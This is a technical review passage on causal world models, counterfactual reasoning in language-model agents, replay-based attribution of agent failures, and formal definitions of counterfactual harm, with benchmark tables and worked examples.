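*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model if it makes good decisions under a wide range of changes to its environment, because anyone could reconstruct the model from its choices. For example, suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet, and we want to find q, the chance that the lawn gets wet when the sprinkler is on. We tell the agent that someone will turn the sprinkler on with probability p and will otherwise make sure the lawn is dry. The chance of a wet lawn is then p × q, so as we raise p, a perfect bettor switches from "dry" to "wet" when p × q passes 0.5.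 If it switches at p = 0.625, q must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Other changes reveal the other causal relationships in the same way.

If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best ones, the reconstructed model has a small error that grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under all these changes.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must handle changes to every variable in the environment, including random mixtures of changes, and it must know which change has occurred. The theorem holds for almost all decision tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, as with a bet or a diagnosis. This excludes planning, where an agent chooses actions for their effects on the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can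 work without this assumption.

The causal model in this theorem consists of a causal graph and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. This is enough to answer interventional questions but not, in general, counterfactual ones. In the first section's coin example, the treatment either did nothing or reversed every patient's outcome, and no experiment could distinguish the two possibilities. The best treatment decisions are the same in both cases, so an agent could always make the best decision and still be unable to say whether the treatment had cured a particular patient.

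Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover planning directly. Their agent pursues goals made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The environment has a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Its rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate whose error is at most

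√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. For example, if the agent must choose between a lever working at most 30 times in 50 pulls and the lever working more often than that, its choice is evidence of how often it expects the lever to work. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most about 0.03 if it can handle goals of 501 steps.

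However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. They also note that pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment. If a switch turns on a lamp and a fan together, a robot can use it without knowing whether the fan gets its power through the lamp, but it needs to know this once someone removes the lamp. As its title indicates, the follow-up *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

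These theorems don't show that language models have accurate world models. Both assume an agent that does nearly as well as possible across a whole class of tasks, and high benchmark scores don't establish that. This condition may be stricter than necessary. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a good model from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. Even so, they caution that the theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't imply that a language model could state this information when asked what would happen next. If an agent already chooses nearly perfectly, writing out predictions can't improve its choices much.

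### Do a model's own predictions tell it anything new?

Chen and Chen tested this by changing only the note the planner read about each action. They used 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, each with four options: the best action, two other possible actions and one that was impossible at that point. A separate planning program, given the location of everything, worked out the best action. The table shows how often three open models chose correctly.

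| Note about each action | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Own predictions, attached to the wrong actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| True outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| True outcome with success and failure swapped | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |

The models clearly used the notes, since true outcomes helped and false ones hurt. Their own predictions made almost no difference.

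Predictions mainly needed to be right about whether an action would work at all. Llama predicted success for 86% of the actions that would fail. The two larger models made this mistake for only about a quarter of them, but most of the failures they caught were impossible actions they had already ranked last. Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it received Qwen's predictions, so predictions from a more knowledgeable model can help.

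The gain from true outcomes overstates how much a better world model could help. If the best move is to open a closed cupboard, the true outcome includes what is inside, which can't be known in advance. When Chen and Chen hid the newly visible objects, the gain fell to 7.2 points for Llama and about 2.5 points for the other two models.

In full games, the models' own predictions seemed much more useful. Each of the two larger models played 134 games:

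| | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, without scoring options | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Score the options without notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Score with a note of what the agent saw there before | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Score with own predictions | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Score with true outcomes | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Chen and Chen conclude that writing a prediction mainly reminds the agent of information it already has. In a long game, the agent has to search through a lot of text to find out whether it has already looked in a cupboard, and the prediction restates this when it's needed. Qwen made fewer repeat visits when it wrote predictions, and simple reminders produced two thirds of the gain that predictions did. The remaining third is four games, too few to tell whether predictions help in any way beyond reminding the agent.

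The scoring step made Gemma perform worse, and adding predictions only brought it back to about the level it reached when it acted immediately. A study that compared only the second and fourth rows would have found that prediction clearly helped both models.

Knowing and predicting are also harder to separate than the paper's title suggests. When Qwen followed a prediction that the object it needed would be in a new place, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits without predictions. Chen and Chen count these predictions as restatements of the agent's beliefs about where things tend to be, but those beliefs are about the world and were right often enough to be useful.

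### An exact simulator that agents seldom use well

If inaccurate predictions were the only problem, giving agents a perfect simulator should solve it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models an exact copy of their environment in which to try actions first. The tasks included crossing ice without falling through, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes into position. The models could ignore the copy if they wanted. These are the average results for five of the nine, all from 2025 or earlier:

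| Model | Tasks in which it used the copy | Success without the copy | Success with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the copy, one did the same and two improved slightly. When the researchers required the models to simulate before acting, performance fell further. Common problems included looping and repeatedly replanning without making progress.

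Part of the decline may come from how the test counts steps. In the published procedure, a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited turns just as a real one does, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer real actions left. Qian and colleagues also found that agents that simulated more often had lower success rates. They interpret the extra simulation as a sign of confusion, which seems right, but harder tasks would also lead to more simulation and more failures.

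In Chen and Chen's experiment, the planner supplied the true outcome of every option, and this helped. Qian and colleagues let the agent decide what to simulate, and observed that models tended to use simulation to confirm a single guess. That is of limited use for choosing an action, which requires comparing alternatives. Qian and colleagues suggest having the agent propose several possibilities and simulate each, as the planner at the start of this section does.

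### Better predictions, similar plans

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* with a small test of Gemma 4 26B. They gave the model no predictions, noisy predictions or perfect ones, and compared its actions with a teacher's. Its actions matched the teacher's better with perfect predictions than with none, and worse with noisy predictions than with none.

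They then built WorldEvolver, which improves a language model's predictions without retraining it. It stores what happened after earlier actions and writes rules for itself when a prediction is wrong. It can also hide predictions when the model's confidence is low. They measured both prediction and planning in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments. The table shows results for Gemma 4 26B with a standard agent and includes two earlier methods, RAWM and ITP. A prediction counts as right only if it matches the game's text.

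| | ALFWorld: predictions right | ALFWorld: tasks completed | ScienceWorld: predictions right | ScienceWorld: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | – | 23.9% | – | 44.4% |
| ITP | 1.5% | 25.4% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| RAWM | 20.1% | 22.4% | 14.9% | 43.3% |
| WorldEvolver, all predictions shown | 52.9% | 24.6% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| WorldEvolver, unsure predictions hidden | 52.9% | 26.1% | 51.6% | 52.2% |

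In ALFWorld, the agent completed more tasks with the method that had the worst predictions than with RAWM. With WorldEvolver, whose predictions were far better, it completed one more of the 134 tasks than with no world model, or three more when uncertain predictions were hidden. WorldEvolver's improvement was larger in ScienceWorld. With GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, WorldEvolver helped in two of four settings and hurt in the other two, but the differences were within the margin of error.

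Clearing the system's memory between tasks had a similarly uneven effect. In ScienceWorld, the share of correct predictions fell from 51.6% to 20.7%, while the share of completed tasks fell by only about one point. Zhang and colleagues explain that a wrong prediction matters only if it changes what the agent does and the agent can't recover after seeing the real result. Recovery was easier in these tests because the agent had five attempts at each task and kept its memory between attempts at the same task. An agent with only one attempt at something irreversible would probably depend much more on its predictions.

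*World Reasoning Arena* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares video world models, and in its results better prediction seems more closely tied to better planning. A language model that can read images proposed actions for a robot, a world model showed the likely result of each, and the language model picked the result closest to the goal. PAN, the predecessor of PAN 2, scored highest on predicting single steps, with 56.1, and raised planning success by 26.7 percentage points in household scenes and 23.4 on a tabletop. Nvidia's Cosmos 2 came second on single steps, with 31.1, but it raised planning success by only 4.3 points on the tabletop and not at all in household scenes. The comparison covers only four world models, PAN's household gain represents four extra successes in 15 scenes, and the team that built PAN also built the test.

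### Web agents and practice in simulation

WebDreamer, the best-known success for planning by prediction with language models, predicts the result of each click before choosing one. Chen and Chen report that it raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on a set of web tasks from 26.0% to 37.0%. The baseline agent acted at once, so the 11-point gain includes any benefit from considering several options and having a description of each. In ALFWorld, Qwen gained 15.7 points over acting at once, of which 6.7 came from scoring the options without any predictions. Chen and Chen also cite another web study, which found that using a prompted world model could be worse than using none, although the same agent chose far better when it saw true outcomes.

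Prediction may be more useful for training agents than for guiding each action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, introduces two language models trained specifically to predict how an environment will respond to an agent. Given the history so far and the agent's next action, they generate the environment's response, such as an error message or the contents of a new screen. The team trained them on more than 10 million recorded interactions with environments such as search engines, command lines, websites and phone apps.

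The Qwen Team used these models in two ways. In the first, an agent practised in simulated environments and improved more than an agent trained only in real ones. A simulator can produce situations that are otherwise rare, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation. In the second, a model learned to predict responses before it was trained as an agent, which improved results on seven benchmarks. In both cases, the agent benefits from what it learns beforehand, so it doesn't need to predict correctly before each action.

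The paper also cites a theorem by Richens and colleagues to support the idea that an agent able to predict feedback "can in principle perform no worse" than one that can't. The theorem doesn't establish this, though the idea is reasonable if the agent can ignore bad predictions. Many of the agents in the experiments above did perform worse.

### Would a good score on what-if questions mean better plans?

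A what-if question usually takes for granted that the imagined action happens. For example, "What would have happened if she had opened the door?" assumes that she could have opened it. In ALFWorld, the models often failed to see that an action wouldn't work, and these errors affected their choices the most. A model could therefore do well on what-if questions and still waste turns on impossible actions.

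A what-if question specifies which alternative to consider and, in tests like CounterBench, states all the rules. A planner has to think of the alternatives itself and know how its environment works, so a model that answers such questions well may still plan badly. An agent may also plan well despite poor answers, because it can see the result of each action and correct its course, or because it already acts on knowledge that it describes badly.

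Choosing what to do rarely requires answering a counterfactual question, but it often requires abduction, which means inferring something hidden from what the agent has seen. If a door doesn't move when an agent pushes it, the agent should infer that the door may be locked before it predicts what another push would do. *Executable Counterfactuals* requires the same kind of inference because the model has to work out a hidden number, so it may be more informative about planning than a test that states all the relevant facts.

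Zhang and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Chen and Chen all measured prediction and planning in the same systems. But they tested predictions of what would happen next and did not include a what-if test such as CounterBench or WhatIfBench, so they provide only indirect evidence about scores on such tests. In a direct study, a correlation between what-if scores and planning success would mean little unless it held among models of similar general ability, because stronger models tend to plan better and, as the WhatIfBench ranking suggests, to score higher on what-if questions.

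## After a failure, can models tell what would have avoided it?

After an agent fails, its developers want to know which action it should have taken differently. This is a counterfactual question in the strict sense, because everything else about that run has to stay fixed while one action changes, including hidden circumstances such as a website being down. Because the run happens on a computer, researchers can sometimes restore an earlier point and try a different action.

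### How a rerun can credit the wrong change

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, describe an agent that handles customer requests for a simulated online shop. In one failed run, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries. The log ended like this:

| Step | Action |
|---|---|
| 41 | Refund €26.97 for a late order |
| 42 | Refund €2.66 for another late order |
| 43 | Email the customer about the compensation |
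| 44 | Declare the task finished |

The automatic check found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email. Suppose a developer suspects step 42, makes a trivial change there, such as rewording the reason for the refund, and lets the agent continue. The agent then has to write the email again and may include what it left out before. When Canale and Soulis replayed step 42 unchanged, the agent succeeded in three out of five attempts, so the developer would have a good chance of seeing a success and crediting the new wording.

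To avoid this mistake, Canale and Soulis replay the original action as well as the proposed one, five times each, and subtract one success rate from the other. These are three of the changes that models proposed for this run:

| Proposed change | Success with the change | Success with the original action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 points |
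| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 points |
| Refund €12.26 at step 42 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 points |

Across the 62 failed runs in the test, replaying a random step unchanged led to success 27.7% of the time. If the test didn't subtract this rate, even a useless diagnosis would often seem to work. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids full reruns because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

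The subtraction still doesn't hold everything fixed, because the agent samples its later actions afresh each time, even though the shop is in the same state. It therefore measures how much the change raises the chance of success from that point, which is slightly different from whether this particular run would have succeeded. To find out whether it would have, researchers also have to reuse the run's random draws.

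It is easy to restore a saved run incorrectly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of 24 situations in a test where tools fail at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 situations when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and once the researchers restored it, every copy matched the original. No language model was involved and the final grades never differed, so we don't know whether this problem has distorted any published diagnosis. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found no reports of how often restored runs match the originals for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

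### Naming the agent and the step

Most tests of failure attribution give a model the log of a failed run and compare its answer with a label, without replaying the run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known of these tests, Who&When, which has 184 failures from multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts chose the labels by reading the logs, which took them about 84 hours, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

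GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. On the runs from automatically generated teams, which have at most ten steps, GPT-4o found the right step 15.3% of the time without the correct answer to the task, while random guessing would have found it 19.1% of the time.

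Later methods do much better. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists 52% as the best published step accuracy on the generated teams. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 34.5% on the longer runs, which come from a hand-built system, though each of its test sets has only 29 of these runs. An early mistake, such as clicking the wrong link, often leads to a series of more obvious errors, so the second paper's method uses a language model's internal activity to score how suspicious each step looks, then passes some of each step's score back to the earlier steps that step depended on.

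On a different test set, a model trained by Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) in *ASCon* found the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without special training for the task, scored 54.3% and 32.7%. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the highest step accuracy in *RecordRoute*, 90.9% on Who&When Pro, but their method scored only 27.1% on TraceElephant, a set of failures that agents produced on their own.

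### Why planted errors are easier to find

*ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro was built by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. Its labels are more reliable than an expert's opinion because each run is known to have succeeded without the error. But an inserted error can be recognisable from its wording.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that reads an agent's reasoning one step at a time, so it can't check whether a step contradicts an earlier one. It still found 100% of the planted errors in one agent system and 95.2% in another. On the first system, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59%.

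In 310 of that system's 311 runs, the written reasoning stopped at the planted error, which was another clue to the error's location. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. The method with the 90.9% score also ranks steps by their words and characters, so much of its success may come from similar cues.

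On another test, which mixes planted and natural failures, a classifier that reads only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. The planted and natural failures also come from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the contrast. Even so, scores on planted errors are weak evidence of how well a method will explain a real failure.

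### Which step is the decisive one?

With natural failures, the right answer can depend on the definition. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Suppose an agent misspells a name in a search at step 2, fixes the spelling at step 3 and adds up some figures wrongly at step 9. If we correct step 2 and make every later step correct, the run succeeds. Read literally, the definition therefore makes step 2 the decisive error, although the misspelling did no harm. The experts would presumably have chosen step 9, which is the sensible answer.

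Naagarajan and Streif instead look for the point at which success became impossible. They replayed 596 failures of a customer-service agent and found such a point in only 66. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task, and by convention the label is the step where it gave up. A rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on several of their sets of runs. When the agent stopped too soon, it is correct to say that it should have kept going, but a model can name the last step without understanding anything about the run. The best rule based only on a step's position does much worse on Who&When, scoring 16% on the generated teams and 12% on the hand-built system.

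Some failures have no single decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that people can reasonably blame different steps, and collects several annotators' answers with their reasons. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses replay to divide credit among steps by their average contribution when changed alone or together with others. In a small artificial example where two steps jointly produced an effect of 0.91, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third step almost nothing. Shah has validated the method only on artificial examples.

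### Scoring the repair

ReplayRCA scores a diagnosis by whether the proposed change works, so it doesn't need a label. Each of 13 models read 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. The models were told that each run had failed but not why, and could replace one action per run. The original agent then continued by itself.

| Model | Success after the change | Gain over replaying the original action |
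|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6% | +45.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | +42.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | +36.1 points |
| Random step, no change | 27.7% | −0.6 points |

No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. But all 13 models did far better than chance, so current models can often find a single action that would have made success much more likely. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model found a repair.

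A repair can succeed without identifying the original mistake. Many of the proposed actions just made the agent read a document or an order that it had skipped. Canale and Soulis also rescored the models by how often they chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first in this new ranking, whose correlation with the original ranking was only 0.43. Agreement among models about where a run went wrong is therefore a poor substitute for testing the repair.

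All the failures came from small models working in a simulated shop. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that happened reliably, which makes the effect of a repair easier to measure. A failure that happens once in a hundred runs would be much harder to diagnose this way.

### What would the agent have done in another situation?

Developers may also want to know how an agent would have behaved if its situation had been different. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its random choice among possible tokens can be expressed as

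chosen token = the token v with the largest score(v) + noise(v).

Earlier methods generate a counterfactual by inferring the noise from what the model wrote, changing the prompt, and running the model again with the same noise.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows why reusing the noise can give odd answers. An agent in a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and options 1 and 3 are cautious. Because the agent chose "2", the noise for that token was probably high. Reusing that noise makes "2" more likely in the jungle too, although there it is the reckless choice.

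Pona and colleagues apply the three steps from the first section to the meaning of the action:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden factors behind the observed meaning, which here is caution.
2. Use those factors to estimate how likely the agent is to be cautious in the jungle.
3. Convert this estimate back into probabilities for the available options.

Suppose the model would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the second step gives a 90% chance of caution. Options 1 and 3 share that 90% in their usual proportions, so option 1 gets 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.54 and option 3 gets 0.36. Option 2 gets the remaining 0.10.

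If a program samples its tokens this way, the token-level answer correctly shows what it would have written with the same random numbers. But those numbers have nothing to do with caution, so the answer is a bad guide to the agent's character. The abstract method assumes that caution carries over from one situation to the other, and someone has to choose which traits carry over. In tests on text games, short biographies and Reddit comments, its answers stayed closer in meaning to the original behaviour than token-level answers did. The method is designed to keep answers close in this way, so the tests don't establish that the agent would really have behaved as it predicts.

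### A set of possible outcomes

Whether a different action would have avoided a failure also depends on how the environment would have responded to it. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) considers a mobile network operator who asks a language model to configure a base station. After the model does so and reports the results, the operator wonders what would have happened with a different request.

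The method reuses the model's own noise, which the system can record. It infers the network's hidden conditions from how the network responded, then simulates the new configuration under those conditions. In 100 test cases, the average error in predicted data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 when the new request was sent to the actual network under fresh random conditions. The simulator was more accurate, despite being imperfect, because it used the conditions inferred from the original response.

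An extension called conformal counterfactual generation produces several possible reports instead of one. It guarantees, with a chosen high probability, that at least one of them is close in meaning to the report the operator would have received. The operator isn't told which one. The probability applies across cases in general, so a particular set may not contain a close match.

Choosing how many reports a set needs requires calibrating the method on cases with known counterfactual outcomes. As with other conformal methods, the guarantee holds for new cases only if they are like the calibration cases. Farzaneh and colleagues could obtain the true outcomes because their "real" network was an emulator, which they ran again with the same random seed. The operator of a physical network couldn't do that, and would have to calibrate on an emulator without knowing whether the guarantee held for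 the physical network.

### Testing an alternative before learning from it

Many agents write down lessons after a failure, but a plausible lesson may be wrong. Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, make the agent test a correction before storing it. Suppose a database query for people aged at least 18 uses "age > 18" and so leaves out everyone who is exactly 18. CounterMem does the following:

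1. It proposes up to four small edits, such as changing ">" to ">=".
2. It runs each edit from a copy of the original state and checks the result.
3. If an edit improves the result, it stores the correction together with the conditions under which it applies, such as a request that includes the boundary value.
4. On a later task, a trained selector offers the agent one stored correction or none.

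Pu and colleagues added CounterMem to two standard agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion, using the open model gpt-oss-120b. Scores rose on all 12 benchmarks for both designs, by an average of 12.6 points. The table shows the average gains in four of the six subject areas when the researchers removed parts of the method.

| Version | Gain for ReAct | Gain for Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | +18.5 | +8.2 |
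| Corrections tested but not stored | +7.1 | +3.4 |
| Corrections stored but not tested | +5.2 | +2.1 |
| Tested corrections offered for the wrong decisions | −1.1 | −0.9 |

Testing and storing corrections both matter, and so does knowing when they apply. On tasks that looked similar but required a different answer, the rate of harmful use rose from 11.8% to 34.2% when the researchers removed the stored conditions. The exact gains may be less reliable than the overall pattern. In the same experiments, letting ReAct generate extra candidate answers surprisingly lowered its coding score from 48.7 to 38.1, which may mean that the scores are quite noisy.

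CounterMem needs an automatic check and a state it can copy or reset. Queries, proofs and computer code usually allow this. But an agent that has sent an email to a customer can't withdraw it and try another wording. It would need a simulator, and the simulator's accuracy would limit the quality of the lesson.

### Hindsight and the wrong lesson

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). They also tend to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew (outcome bias). Models could have the same biases when they review failures, since they are usually told in attribution tests that the run failed.

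The closest evidence comes from a second part of ReplayRCA, in which models supervised runs without knowing how they would end. A supervisor saw each irreversible action before the agent took it, and could replace one action per run. Four models did both tasks on the same 62 failures:

| Model | Gain when reviewing afterwards | Gain when supervising live |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
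| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's difference was statistically significant. When supervising, it often stepped in early and made the agent look something up, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. A model that explains failures well may be worse at preventing them. This isn't evidence of hindsight bias, because knowing that a run failed helps a model decide where to look.

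However, knowing the correct answer to the task doesn't always help. In the Who&When experiments, it raised GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy from 15.3% to 25.5% on the generated teams, but accuracy on the hand-built system was 8.8% without the answer and 7.0% with it. In neither experiment did the model have to judge whether the agent's decision was reasonable. To test directly for outcome bias, researchers could show a model the same decision with a good result and with a bad one, and compare its verdicts.

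Outcome bias would matter most for agents that learn from their failures. Suppose an agent can get a file from server A, which works 95% of the time, or server B, which works 80% of the time. It chooses A, but A is down and B is working. Choosing B would have avoided this failure, and a replay with the same outage would confirm it. But an agent that learned to prefer B would fail four times as often. To learn which server to prefer, the agent would have to compare them over many runs, with outages sampled anew in each run.

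## What harm can follow when a model misjudges the alternatives?

A wrong lesson about which server to use costs an agent some failed downloads. When an agent chooses medicines or manages money, a wrong belief about the alternatives can hurt someone, and saying how much it hurt them requires a counterfactual. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm an action did by how much worse it left a person than the baseline outcome, which is what would have happened in the same case under some default action:

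harm = Σ P(y* under the default action | a, y) × max(0, value(y*) − value(y)).

Here the agent took action a, the outcome was y, and the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action could have led to. The probabilities require abduction from the observed outcome. Because of the max(), only cases where the default would have turned out better count as harm. A matching formula for benefit covers the cases where it would have turned out worse. An action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected value minus that of the default.

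### Two drugs with the same survival rate

Suppose half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. A risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. Richens and colleagues assume that three independent traits determine what happens to each patient: whether they would recover untreated, whether they respond to the mild drug, and whether they are allergic to the risky one. If the default is no treatment, 100 patients divide up like this:

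| | Mild drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive with or without the drug | 50 | 40 |
| Saved by the drug | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Would die with or without the drug | 20 | 10 |

The mild drug harms nobody, and the risky drug harms 10% of patients. The 10% figure assumes that the allergy is unrelated to the ability to recover. Without that assumption, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, and a trial couldn't narrow the range.

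To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected value, where λ is the weight the agent gives to harm. The mild drug then scores 0.8 and the risky drug scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any positive λ chooses the mild one.

Avoiding harm in this sense is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has put $80 into an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. With a small penalty it enlarges the investment, and with a large one it cancels, because it treats ordinary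 market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default, makes the trade if λ, the weight on harm, is above about 12. Below that, it also multiplies the investment by 20.

Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%. This result relies on an assumed link between a patient's responses with and without the drug, which an ordinary trial can't check.

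### When the conditions change

An agent that learns only from outcomes may seem to avoid harm until conditions change. Suppose a hospital knows that the riskier of two drugs kills some patients, so it trains an agent with a reward that deducts extra points for any death after that drug. The agent learns to prescribe the milder drug. Then a manufacturing change swaps the drugs' effects, while survival stays at 80% with either one. Even if the agent retrains on the new records, its reward still deducts extra points for deaths after the drug that used to be risky, so it keeps prescribing the other. For every 100 patients treated, that drug now kills 10 who would otherwise have lived.

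Richens and colleagues prove that any reward that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, including one learned from human feedback, can lead to needless harm. Harm is needless when another action would have had at least as much expected value and less expected harm. The proof applies when the agent has a default action and at least two others, and the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the others. Some change in how actions lead to outcomes will then make the highest-scoring policy needlessly harmful, even after retraining. An agent that subtracts harm directly from its score, with any positive weight λ, never has this problem.

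The theorem doesn't address how likely such a change is, and it assumes that the harm-averse agent has the true structural causal model. Without that knowledge, the agent in the hospital example couldn't tell from survival rates that the drugs had swapped effects. It would need other evidence, such as allergy tests or post-mortems. A model could apply a perfect definition of harm and still prescribe the wrong drug if it was wrong about how the drugs worked.

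### When something else would have done the same damage

Ten of the patients in the table die from the risky drug but would have died of the disease without it. The formula counts no harm to them, although the drug killed them. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, consider this a mistake. They use an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so a simple comparison with what would have happened otherwise implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

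Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by holding some of the actual facts fixed. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. In their definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than an alternative and below a default level of well-being. The default level distinguishes harm from a failure to help. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

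The two definitions give different figures for the drugs. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, calculate that the risky drug harms 20% of patients and the mild drug 16%. They count every death from the risky drug, including patients who would have died anyway. The mild drug kills nobody, but 20 of every 100 patients who take it still die, and 80% of those, or 16, would have survived on the risky drug. These 16 count as harmed because the definition compares a treatment with every alternative, and because Beckers and colleagues think patients with such effective drugs available should expect to be cured.

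Richens and colleagues reply that people don't normally call a medicine harmful because another one would have worked better. For cases like the cannonball, they have a version of their formula that counts only some causal paths from the action to the outcome. They also give a counterexample to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning, his officer decides not to attempt a rescue, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted the rescue, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. But if we hold fixed that this other sharpshooter didn't fire, the rescue would have worked. The rival definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although the officer couldn't have saved him.

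Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which causal paths to count lets an analyst tailor the result. Richens and colleagues answer that a question about harm, like "Is this treatment effective?", is ambiguous until someone chooses a comparison. Both definitions leave important choices to the user, who must set a default action and sometimes a set of paths for the Richens definition, or a default level of well-being for the Beckers definition.

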